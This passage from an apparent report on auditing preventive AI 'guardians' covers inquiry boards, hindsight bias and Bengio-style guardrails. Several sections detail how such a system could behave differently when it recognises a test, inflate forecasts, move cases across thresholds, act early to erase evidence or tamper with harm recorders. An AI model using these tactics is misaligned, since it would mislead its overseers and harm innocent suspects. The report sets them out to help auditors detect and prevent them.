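The same report includes harmless test cases, though they tested the chatbot's replies rather than the alerts. After the launch, ChatGPT offered a hotline or other professional help in 74 per cent of the 201 cases where the psychiatrists thought it was warranted. It also offered help in 27 of 30 conversations about attention deficit disorder where they thought it was unwarranted. Testing only dangerous cases would have missed these unneeded offers, and a system that alerted parents after every conversation would have passed such a test.

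### When the system recognises the test

The planted teenagers weren't in danger, so an employee who recognized one as a test would have been right not to alert a parent. There is no evidence that any employee did, but the possibility is why a planted case has to be convincing, and AI systems may be harder to fool than people.

Suppose a guardian recognises 80 per cent of planted harmless cases as tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real harmless cases for tests. It raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the cases it classifies as tests and in 30 per cent of the rest. The auditor will measure a false alarm rate of about 7 per cent, while the rate among real people is about 29 per cent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote ordinary software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and switched on the full pollution controls only then. A guardian could learn to do something similar,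 without any intent to deceive, if its developers trained it on earlier audits.

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people were both better at this when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task, which is what a guardian does. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently during one.

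An auditor can make planted cases harder to spot by building them from past cases with the names and dates changed, and by sending them through the same channels as real ones. The auditor can also test them by training a separate model to tell planted cases from real ones. If that model succeeds, the guardian probably could too, and the auditor should improve the planted cases before relying on the results.

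A holdout is much less vulnerable to this problem. Its cases are real, and the guardian submits its forecast before the random draw, so nothing in the file could reveal which suspects the guardian will have to leave alone.

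## Retrospective inquiry boards

An inquiry board is an independent body that reviews past interventions with access to the underlying evidence. A holdout can show what share of a guardian's arrests are needless, but finding out whether a particular man was detained needlessly requires investigating his case. A board can read the guardian's file, question the police and check facts that nobody had time to check before the arrest. It can't observe Y(0) either, so it still has to judge what would have happened, though its judgement may be much better informed than the guardian's forecast.

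Two reviews of surveillance are useful models, though neither concerned an AI system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In Britain, David Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) examined four powers that let the intelligence agencies gather data in bulk, much of it about people not suspected of anything. In both cases, agencies with secret evidence said that they had helped to prevent attacks, and outsiders had to decide how much of this to believe.

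### How a board works

The board needs a written mandate, and a narrow one can limit its conclusions. Anderson's terms of reference covered only the "operational case" for the powers, meaning whether they were useful and whether other methods could have achieved the same results. Ministers left Parliament to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The American board's statute required it to balance the fight against terrorism with privacy, so it could recommend ending a programme that had some use.

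A board also needs money and members. The president appoints the American board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. But the board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. When it studied the telephone records, it had a full-time chairman, four part-time members limited to 60 days of work a year, and two permanent staff. A board that small could examine only a few of a guardian's cases, even if the operator did nothing to obstruct it.

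The agencies chose most of the cases in both reviews. This is a serious weakness, because an operator that picks its own best cases can look good even if most of its interventions are needless. A guardian's board should therefore draw most of its cases at random from the full log, and add some that suspects have complained about. Suppose it draws 20 of the year's 200 interventions at random and judges that 5 were probably needless. If it reviewed all 200, it would probably reach the same verdict on between 9 and 49 per cent of them. That range is wide, but 20 cases chosen by the operator would support no estimate. A board could sample OpenAI's referrals to the police in the same way.

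Board members need security clearance to see secret evidence. Anderson had to recruit people who already had it, because the highest level takes about six months to obtain. His technical expert had been a director at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, until 2005. Such a person knows which questions to ask but may share the agency's assumptions. The team questioned about 85 officials, read intelligence reports from the time and watched analysts at work. Anderson asked for internal documents about how useful the powers were, including any that hurt the agencies' case, and received them unredacted. The review lasted two months, and by early July GCHQ alone had spent more than 1,340 staff hours on it. Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group, had cautiously welcomed the decision to hold the review.

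A guardian's board would mostly hear from people who believe the intervention was needed, so it should appoint an advocate to argue that it wasn't. The advocate would see the same evidence as the board, question the same witnesses and ask for further searches. Britain already uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to represent people who aren't allowed to see the evidence against them. Anderson's team included one, who served as a member of the review and didn't represent a side. The American board recommended a similar panel of lawyers for the secret court that authorises surveillance. Former judges of that court had said they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual requests, but wanted opposing arguments when they ruled on new programmes.

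Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss it with the suspect, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only he could give. A board reviewing a guardian's interventions would have the same problem.

Finally, the board publishes its findings, with any dissents. Anderson's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), which he wrote as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, was published without redactions or a confidential annex. The public could read everything he had told the prime minister, but he had to leave out details of some of the most important cases.

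### Two possible verdicts

To decide whether an intervention was necessary, the board judges whether the harm would have occurred without it. The board can use any evidence that has turned up since the intervention, and it should state its answer as a probability because it will rarely be certain.

The verdict "acting was reasonable on what was known" is about the decision, so the board should reach it using only what the guardian knew or could have found out in time. If the police discover a bomb an hour after the arrest, the board should not count that discovery as evidence for this verdict.

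The two verdicts require different responses. If an arrest was reasonable but probably needless, the state could compensate the person arrested without punishing anyone. If an arrest was unreasonable but happened to stop a real attack, the operator still has to fix the guardian, because the same reasoning will later lead to harmless people being arrested. The board should therefore publish both verdicts and avoid the word "justified", which could mean either reasonable or necessary.

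### Evidence found after the intervention

After an arrest, police search homes, read messages and question associates. Years later a defector or an archive may add more. Bayes' rule, which the auditor already used for precursors, is easier to apply to a series of discoveries in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the discovery is if the threat was real than if it wasn't. Suppose the board starts with a probability of 0.40 that a suspect was planning an attack, which is odds of 0.40 to 0.60, or about 0.67.

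| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability that the plan was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Police find bomb parts | 10 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| Police search and find nothing | 1/5 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The board can multiply the odds again for a second discovery only if that discovery adds new information. If police find detonators in the same bag as the explosive, anyone who had one would probably have had the other. Counting the two separately would raise the probability from 0.87 to 0.99 without good reason. A discovery is also safer to count if the guardian registered it as a precursor before the arrest.

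Evidence of capability is often weak evidence of intent. The explosives would also be in the man's garage if he meant to sell them, or if he had stolen them from a quarry and didn't know what to do with them. The likelihood ratio can be as high as 10 only if few suspects without a plan have explosives. A message in which he names the station and the date is stronger evidence of intent, although people also write such messages to impress their friends.

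Even a real plan might have failed. Suppose there was a 0.80 chance that he would have gone through with it and built a working bomb, and a 0.70 chance that nobody else would then have stopped him. The probability that the bomb would have gone off is

0.87 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.49

The board could be fairly sure that the plan was real and still think the arrest was slightly more likely than not to have been unnecessary. The chance that the plan would have succeeded without the arrest is hard to estimate because it depends on safeguards that were never tested in this case, such as a station guard or a worried sister. Operators have an incentive to ignore these safeguards, and critics have an incentive to assume they would have worked.

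### The 54 counterterrorism events

After newspapers revealed the telephone records programme in June 2013, President Obama said that this kind of surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. The intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 cases, often described in public debate as 54 disrupted plots. The agencies themselves claimed only that one or both of two programmes had "contributed to a success story".

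Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone records. The other programme, known as Section 702, collected the messages of foreigners abroad. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified material, reviewed the 12 cases and sorted them by how the records had helped. A case could fall into more than one category.

| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
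| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped to sort leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced the emails to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Someone the police had questioned about Zazi warned him, and he flew home. He later said he and his associates had abandoned the plan when they learned of the surveillance. The telephone records provided a number belonging to one of these associates, whom the FBI already knew about and arrested four months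 later.

The plot was almost certainly real, and the investigation probably prevented an attack. But the result would have been the same without the telephone records. A board reviewing a guardian should likewise ask separately whether somebody had to stop the suspect and whether the guardian was needed to do it.

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI of an indirect link between his number and one used by the Somali group al-Shabaab. A court convicted him and three others of sending the group money, but he had not planned an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, because it had investigated him before and his number was already connected to other open investigations.

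Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid. It didn't know that he was in San Diego or that he would become one of the hijackers. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Khalid had a visa for the United States but failed to tell the FBI.

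This reply is good evidence that nobody needed the whole country's phone records to find him, but weaker evidence that somebody would have found him without them, because simpler methods were available at the time and nobody used them. When a board says that other safeguards would have stopped a threat, it should check how often those safeguards work in practice.

Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns. The board answered that the records had given no warning of three attempted attacks, on the subway, on an airliner at Christmas 2009 and in Times Square. It voted three to two to recommend ending the programme.

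Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argued that a preventive programme needs a longer trial because its value might not appear until the next large plot. No board can refute this argument by reviewing past cases, and an operator could make it indefinitely. Brand also proposed regular formal reassessments, which would at least force the operator to keep producing evidence. The other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority gave too much weight to foiled attacks and too little to helping investigators choose between leads. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy.

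Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the records with the phone companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reviewed the replacement too. Starting in 2016, the NSA had found a series of data errors, and in most of these cases it had unknowingly used inaccurate numbers to decide whose records to request next. A board that reviewed only the original programme would have missed these errors.

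### Anderson's review of bulk powers

Anderson began by putting the burden of proof on the agencies. He examined about 60 case studies and asked whether, in each, the power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it. He thought it too simple to ask whether a single power had stopped an attack, because investigators almost always combine several sources.

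For each case, the team also asked whether a less intrusive method would have worked. After kidnappers seized hostages in Afghanistan, GCHQ used communications it had intercepted in bulk to locate the hostages within 72 hours. It then learned from the content of calls that they were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. A warrant aimed at particular phones was not practicable. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception at least one hostage would very probably have died before anyone could attempt a rescue. This is close to a finding that the harm would have occurred, and it is more convincing than most because the kidnappers had already acted on their intentions.

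Liberty had proposed an alternative called contact chaining, in which analysts start with a known suspect and work outwards through the people he contacts. Anderson agreed that it was valuable but described a case in which extremists hid by switching between several means of communication, and contact chaining wouldn't have led to the email address that GCHQ found. In another case, MI5, the domestic security service, wanted to monitor terrorists who met in a place that other people used. Watching the place would have intruded on everyone there, so using bulk data was arguably less intrusive.

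Some of the benefits came from avoiding unnecessary interventions. In one case, phone records quickly showed that the person behind a threat was a known hoaxer, so the police didn't disrupt the public for nothing. A board reviewing a guardian should look for such cases too, because a system that is good at dismissing false threats deserves credit for it.

Anderson found that the agencies had proved their case for three of the powers. The fourth, hacking into devices in bulk, had never been used, and he said the case for it was distinct but not yet proven.

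This review was thorough, but it has gaps that matter for a guardian. Anderson wrote that a few success stories aren't enough and that a reviewer must also look at failures. He found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed, so he had many examples of success but couldn't calculate a success rate. When a search gave no answer, analysts searched again until one did.

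MI5 managers also told the team that once a threat required action, they would always find the resources to act, using other means if they had no bulk data. So some of the attacks in the case studies might have been stopped without the powers, although the delay could have been fatal. Anderson considered this possibility closely in individual cases, but he didn't estimate how many attacks the powers had averted overall, and his evidence wouldn't have supported an estimate.

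### Why the two reviews disagreed

The closest comparison is between the American collection of telephone records and the British power called bulk acquisition, under which phone companies hand over their records to the agencies.

| | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on telephone records | Anderson on bulk acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 12 | 25 |
| Data | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | Can also include locations |
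| Use | About 300 starting numbers in 2012 | 20,042 applications by MI5 in 2015 |
| What counted as success | A concrete difference that other methods couldn't have made | A significant contribution at any stage, compared with alternatives |
| Weighed against privacy | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Minimal value | Crucial in several fields |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the programmes. The NSA could search its records only for chains of contacts leading from a number it reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. British analysts could run more kinds of searches, ran them far more often, and worked on espionage and weapons smuggling as well as terrorism. Anderson accepted the American verdict on the American programme but argued that it didn't apply to the British one.

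Their standards also differed. By Anderson's standard, confirming the phone number of Zazi's associate might count as a contribution to understanding the plot, but by the American standard it hardly mattered, because the FBI already knew about the man. The American standard could be met, though. Anderson notes that the same board later found that the Section 702 programme had led to the discovery of unknown plots and the disruption of some of them.

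A guardian's mandate should set the standard of causation before the board sees any cases. A board can answer yes to "Did the guardian contribute?" much more easily than to "Would the attack have happened without it?", and across 200 interventions a year the choice of question could change most of the verdicts.

### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

Evidence about a preventive intervention can keep arriving for decades. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Israel's government said Iraq would have used it to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Opinion in Washington became more favourable after the Gulf War of 1991, which Iraq fought without a nuclear weapon. Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, thanked the Israeli general who had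 commanded the air force during the raid.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reassessed Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor using Iraqi sources unavailable to earlier writers, including accounts by scientists from the programme. She concluded that at the time of the strike Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons but had no organised programme to do so. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the strike, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme and released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on it. The scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted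 the work.

A board's conclusion therefore depends on how the forecast was worded. If the forecast harm was "Iraq has a nuclear weapon by 1991", it didn't occur, and the strike was either successful or needless. If it was "Iraq starts a dedicated weapons programme", it did occur, and the strike may have provoked it. A board that looked only at the ruined reactor would have missed this possibility, because the new programme was secret and in other buildings.

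The Iraqi sources are strong evidence about what Iraq had decided by 1981, but weaker evidence about what it would have decided later. Iraq was at war with Iran and drifting towards a weapons capability, so it might have started a programme within a few years even without the Israeli attack. Former weapons scientists may also remember their early work as more innocent than it was.

Braut-Hegghammer's findings also don't settle whether the strike was reasonable, because Israel's leaders couldn't interview Iraqi physicists in 1981. A board would have to ask what the leaders knew about the reactor's limits and the inspections, and whether they had considered how Iraq might react. A verdict on Osirak from 1991 would have rested on evidence that now looks badly incomplete, so a guardian should keep its files and let the board reopen old cases.

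### Hindsight

Board members usually know the outcome, and this affects their judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome as too likely.

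In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements about precautions. In one group, 24 per cent thought a city should pay for a bridge operator to reduce the risk of a winter flood. Another group learned that the city hadn't paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

Experts also show outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that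 called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

These experiments suggest that a board would be too harsh on a guardian that left a case alone before an attack. After an intervention, the bias may instead count against having acted, as in the preparedness paradox. The board knows that no bomb went off in March, so it may come to think that an attack was never likely and that the arrest was an overreaction. None of the three experiments tested this situation, so the size of the effect is unknown. Dramatic evidence could also cancel the effect, since a board that has seen photographs of a bomb in a garage may feel that anyone should have known it was there.

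### Withholding the outcome from reviewers

Telling people to ignore what they know doesn't seem to help much. It failed in Fischhoff's experiment, and when Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group a judge's instructions warning about hindsight, its verdicts didn't differ significantly from those of the uninstructed group. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, found that people showed less hindsight bias, though still some, when they had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. The advocate for needlessness could make the board give such an explanation in every case.

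The most direct remedy for hindsight bias is to withhold the outcome from the panel that decides whether the action was reasonable. Its members would read each file as it stood before the intervention, as the analysts who estimate missing outcomes do, but would also say whether they would have acted. A second panel would receive everything discovered since and decide whether the harm would have occurred without the intervention. Because it needs that later evidence, the second panel remains exposed to hindsight bias.

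Here too, the board should mix in cases where the guardian did not intervene, so that reviewers can't assume every file led to an arrest. The board could then identify reviewers who approve of arresting nearly everyone, including people who turned out to be harmless.

Reviewers will recognise a famous case even without the names, and most cases that people want investigated are famous. Staff who prepare the files may also let the outcome influence which documents they include, so they should copy the whole record from the time of the decision or have someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the documents.

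A board can measure its bias by telling half of its reviewers, chosen at random, how each case ended. Suppose the reviewers who don't know the outcomes call 60 per cent of the interventions reasonable, and those who do know call 40 per cent reasonable. Since both groups read the same files, a difference that large across many reviewers would come from knowing the outcome, and the board would have good reason to rely on the 60 per cent figure.

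## Who forecasts, who acts and who keeps the evidence

A board can hide the outcome from its reviewers, but the reviewers still rely on a file that somebody compiled. If the guardian wrote the forecast, carried out the action and kept the record, that file is the guardian's account of its own work. Forecast scores are useful only if the forecasts are honest, follow-up requires a complete list of the cases in which the guardian did not intervene, and the board needs evidence that nobody has filtered.

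The record can be inaccurate even if the operator is honest. If a developer keeps the versions of a guardian that do well in audits and discards the rest, some of those it keeps may do well only because they distort the record.

### Improving the record without improving the guardian

The simplest distortion is to overstate the no-action forecasts. The guardian in the running example made 200 interventions, each with a forecast of 0.40, and claimed 80 averted events. If it had written 0.60 each time, it would have claimed 120, and nothing in the ordinary record would contradict it. Its best strategy is to forecast honestly below the threshold, where outcomes are visible, and exaggerate above it. Good calibration on the 9,800 cases left alone may persuade an auditor to trust the other 200 forecasts.

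The guardian can also define a threat so broadly that the precursors almost always appear. For example, its entries might predict that police will find "at least one of 20 items that attackers use", such as batteries, wire or fertiliser. If each item is in 10 per cent of harmless people's homes, independently of the others, searches will find at least one in 88 per cent of those homes. The guardian can forecast 0.95 every time and score well. But even if every attacker has at least one item, finding one raises the probability of an attack only from 0.40 to 0.43. An outside body should therefore write the list for each type of threat and leave out anything that harmless people commonly own.

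Moving cases across the threshold for intervention hides mistakes. Suppose the guardian gives each of 300 suspects a 0.18 probability of attacking, just under the threshold of 0.20, when the true rate is 0.02. If it leaves them alone, about 6 will attack where it forecast 54, and the auditor will see the error. If it raises all 300 forecasts to 0.21 and intervenes, the auditor can't see how many would have attacked. Acting against harmless people also makes interventions look more effective. If 20 attacks follow 200 interventions, the failure rate is 10 per cent, but adding 200 people who were never going to attack anyone lowers it to 5 per cent.

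An operator that neglected a case could also lower the forecast for that case to make a later attack seem unforeseeable. The auditor needs every version of each forecast, with the time of each change. It should also look closely at borderline cases whenever the number of interventions jumps.

### Early action and the evidence it prevents

A guardian can also act so early that it leaves little evidence for an inquiry to examine. Suppose the guardian flags 100 people a year for searching for bomb-making instructions. If nobody intervened, 20 would buy chemicals, 6 of those would build a bomb, and 5 of those would attack. Suppose also that acting after the searches stops 98 per cent of would-be attackers, compared with 90 per cent after the purchase and 70 per cent after the bomb is built.

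| When the guardian acts | People it acts on | Needless interventions | Attacks not stopped | Chance that a given suspect would have attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the searches | 100 | 95 | 0.1 | 5% |
| After the purchase | 20 | 15 | 0.5 | 25% |
| After the bomb exists | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 83% |

There is a good case for acting early, as in the first row. A conversation with a police officer may be enough at that stage, while a finished bomb calls for an armed raid. If a visit costs £200 and a raid £10,000, the 100 visits cost £20,000 and the six raids £60,000. Early action would also prevent 1.4 more attacks a year.

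But it would send the police to 95 people who were never going to hurt anyone, and a board would struggle to tell them from the other five. The five would have stood out by their purchases and the bomb, but early action prevents both. Unless a suspect left other evidence, such as a message about his plans, the board can't put the chance that he would have attacked much above 5 per cent.

Early action also makes a bad guardian harder to detect. If a guardian claims that a man has already built a bomb and police find an empty garage, the search is evidence against the claim. But if it claims only that he would have built one by the summer, everyone expects the garage to be empty, so the search counts neither for nor against the claim. Both an operator whose threats were imaginary and a conscientious one that wanted to save lives would prefer to act early. Goertzel's AI Nanny is an extreme case,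 since it could stop a technology that was still only an idea in a laboratory.

One response is to tie the severity of the action to the stage of the threat. The guardian could request a visit after the searches, but an arrest only after a purchase. Acting early also makes a holdout much less dangerous, because the police can still intervene later. Suppose the auditor randomly chooses 20 of the 100 people to go unvisited, and the police watch them and step in if they buy chemicals. This adds only about 0.08 expected attacks a year. If the guardian's forecast is accurate, about four of the 20 should buy chemicals, and over several years the auditor can compare the unvisited people with those who received visits. The experiment can't show how many of the buyers would have gone on to attack.

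### Dividing the work among four bodies

When a body judges its own work, the usual remedy is to give parts of that work to others. A guardian's work divides into four roles.

| Role | Task | What separation prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | States the no-action forecast and the precursors | An agency that wants to act can't raise the forecast to justify it | Another body sees the intelligence, and handing over files takes time |
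| Decision-maker | Sets the threshold and orders the action | The forecaster can't intervene on its own authority | Anything from a fraction of a second to hours, depending on whether a rule or a person decides |
| Record-keeper | Receives every entry before the action | The operator can't rewrite, backdate or lose entries | Very little, if the entries arrive sealed |
| Scorer | Fixes the scoring rules and chooses which cases to review | The operator can't count every quiet outcome as an averted attack | No delay, but the scorer eventually has to read secret files |

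Separating the forecaster from the decision-maker is the most expensive change, and the forecaster can still influence decisions. If it knows that the threshold for an arrest is 0.20, it can in effect order one by reporting 0.21. Keeping the threshold secret only helps until the forecaster has seen enough decisions to work it out. It probably helps more to keep the forecaster's budget from growing with the number of interventions. When an attack on a computer network unfolds in seconds, no person can decide in time, so the decision-maker has to be a fixed rule written by someone other than the forecaster.

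If an operator is willing to make only one change, it should be to the record-keeper. The record-keeper needs only the digest of each entry and a copy of the append-only log, so it never has to learn a suspect's name.

A separate scorer can disagree with the developer even when both work from the same report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

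The four bodies can also be formally separate without being independent. If they all run copies of one model, they will probably share its mistakes, and if the operator pays all four, they have a reason to please it. Even four independent bodies can't recover the evidence that an intervention removes.

### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

Two technical proposals are meant to make the forecaster more trustworthy. The first, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), describes a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might exceed a limit. A guardian could use the same method to decide whether to block someone else's action, such as a shipment of chemicals.

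Nobody knows the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, that member may lose. If it adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the danger, but one far-fetched theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore uses only estimates from theories that are plausible enough.

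It does this in four steps:

1. Give every theory a prior probability, and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
4. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts, and block the action if this exceeds the limit.

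Here is an invented example with four theories about a shipment:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Careless customer | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reseller | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Terrorist front | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 0.06. With α at 0.10, the guardrail drops the terrorist theory and uses a 0.10 chance of harm. With α at 0.04, it keeps that theory and uses 0.60. If the limit is 0.20, the guardrail blocks the shipment only at the lower α.

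The guarantee holds if the true theory is among those the system considers and α is smaller than δ times that theory's prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. This is because the chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The paper proves another bound for independent observations, but it holds only after an amount of data that the proof doesn't specify.

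### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions was described by ten yes/no features. A hidden pattern determined which features earned a reward, and each reward included random noise. The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a reward exceeded the best action's average reward, so choosing the best action caused an explosion half the time. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked every action.

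Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes. One used the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't have, and it had no explosions when the limit was low enough. At a limit of 0.1 it had a fair number, because small risks add up. Twenty-five actions with a 0.1 risk each would cause at least one explosion 93 per cent of the time. A guardrail that averaged over the theories did nearly as well as the one that used the true probability.

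The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With values in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious method to averaging, although the test problem was small and the true theory was always on the list.

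For a guardian, the important question is how often the guardrail overestimates harm, and the method is meant to err in that direction. In a separate run of 10,000 episodes without blocking, the estimate was proven to be at or above the truth at least 1 − α/*P* of the time, where *P* is the prior probability of the true theory. The 1,024 possible patterns were equally likely at the start, so *P* was 1/1,024. An α of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an estimate at or above the truth at least 89 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing 95 per cent requires an α below about 0.00005, so a theory with one part in 20,000 of the total probability can still block an action.

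At large values of α the formula guarantees nothing, but the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the minimum. It mostly overestimated the safer actions, and it usually underestimated the most dangerous action, whose true risk was 0.5. A guardian that made the same errors would be too suspicious of harmless people while underestimating the most dangerous plotters.

An overestimate wrongly blocks an action only if it crosses the limit, so these rates aren't rates of needless interventions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because they have no upper bound on how far the estimate can exceed the truth.

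### Checking a blocked action

The researchers could check the guardrail's estimates because they had written the hidden pattern themselves. If a guardian blocks a real shipment, nobody finds out what the buyer would have done. But an auditor with the data and the list of theories could repeat the calculation to find which theory caused the block. If it was the terrorist theory, with a probability of 0.05, the auditor could ask whether that probability was reasonable and whether the theory's other predictions came true. If evidence from other cases later cut the probability to 0.001, the block would look needless in hindsight.

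An auditor gets more from this than from most forecasts, though the guardian could undermine it by blocking every shipment that would have tested the theory.

Bengio and colleagues also consider tampering with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the recording system reports it. Their predictions are identical as long as the recorder works, so no amount of data from a working recorder can show which theory the system should use. An AI system that adopts the second theory could treat disabling the recorder as a way to prevent harm. They suggest counting tampering itself as harm, so that the system has a reason to avoid the first instance. Keeping the recorder out of the guardian's reach would be a useful precaution in any case.

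### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the second proposal, an AI system that forecasts the effects of its own forecasts without preferring any of those effects. Such a system would have no reason to overstate a threat to get someone arrested.

Its training data distinguish facts from claims. Measurements, computations and proofs count as facts. If an informant says that a man has explosives, the data record that the informant said so, and the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The distinction is meant to stop the system from imitating the people whose words it reads, including their goals and lies.

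The developer then trains the system on a fixed set of data to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a prior. The developer may not reward or select a version because of what happens when people use its forecasts, for example by keeping the version whose warnings led to the fewest attacks. Later events may enter a new dataset for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

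The predictor makes forecasts, and separate software makes decisions using explicit criteria that people can audit. Before releasing a forecast, this software has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a limit, the software withholds the forecast. The decision software therefore still relies on the predictor's own estimate of harm.

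The main theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors, meaning those whose use, even behind this check, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. It bounds the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

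The proof is short once *C* and *R* are given, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a major harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Neither number can be calculated in practice. Tests could show that *R* is large but couldn't certify that it is small.

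The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that even a perfect predictor would be safe behind the check. The design is a proposal, and the step that separates facts from claims doesn't yet have a finished algorithm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers harm from a predictor that has developed goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. These exclusions matter a great deal for a guardian. If a lying informant misleads the predictor, for example, the police may arrest a harmless man, and the theorem does not cover that harm.

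The guarantee also assumes that withholding a forecast is safe. If a predictor exaggerated every danger, the software would withhold more forecasts, which counts as caution under the theorem. But a guardian that withholds a warning could let a bomb go off, and one that exaggerates a threat could put someone in jail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where withholding a forecast is risky need a separate analysis, and a guardian nearly always faces that risk.

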